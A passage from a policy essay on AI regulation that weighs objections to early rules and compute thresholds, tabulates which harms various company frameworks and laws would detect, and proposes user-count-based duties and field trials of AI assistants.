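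Others object to making rules this early, whether they apply before release or after. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no provisions for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them while ChatGPT was spreading. Thresholds based on computing power may age badly too. If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two thirds each year, a model that just crosses California's line of 10^26 operations today will have an equally capable successor below Europe's line of 10^25 after

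ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

Anthropic accepts in its framework that capability-based limits may have to replace such numbers. Hassabis would define frontier models by benchmarks and update the tests about every three months, though companies could then tune their models to the benchmarks.

The most convincing reply to this objection is that some rules are useful even if lawmakers have guessed wrong about the danger. Lawmakers don't need to predict what AI will do next to require that an organisation be told when a model has broken into its systems, or to protect employees who report problems. Such rules also produce the evidence that lawmakers need to write later ones. Waiting is also risky, because governments under pressure will act anyway, as the June freeze showed. The objection is much stronger against detailed technical requirements, which a company may have to keep following long after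 they stop making anyone safer.

### Harms that fall outside the rules

The table gives a rough judgement of which harms each arrangement would probably detect, based on its stated scope. It leaves out the Manchester Compact because the Compact's four aims are too general to judge.

| Arrangement | Misuse | Loss of control | Correlated failure | Loss of skill | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
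| Company frameworks | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly |
| EU AI Act and Code | Likely | Likely | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| California and New York laws | If severe | If severe | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The three laboratories' plans | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The three US bills | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The right-hand side is weak because nearly all these arrangements examine a model, while correlated failure, loss of skill and reliance depend on how people and organisations use it. An evaluator could test a model for a year without learning that 100 hospitals had bought software built on it. To find that out, a regulator would need a record of which important services depend on which models, and the laboratories' plans don't require one.

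Regulators with other responsibilities could fill some of the gaps. A health authority can require hospitals to show that their staff can still check prescriptions by hand, as airlines have pilots practise for engine failures. Such regulators can sometimes stop a system, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT under privacy law. But a health authority oversees only hospitals, and nobody has a similar responsibility for people who use a chatbot at home.

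Some duties could also depend on the number of users instead of on capability. The EU's Digital Services Act already does this for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess every year how they affect elections, mental health and other matters. A similar rule for AI assistants could require the largest developers to pay for independent field trials, including some in which people stop using the assistant for a while. These trials wouldn't be expensive, since a few hundred participants can be enough.

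Deciding what to do with a bad result would be harder. Withdrawing an assistant from a billion people could cause more harm than the trial had found, so a regulator would probably do better to order a change to the product. If a trial showed that pupils were learning less, for example, the developer could give them hints by default, which largely removed the harm in the Turkish mathematics trial.
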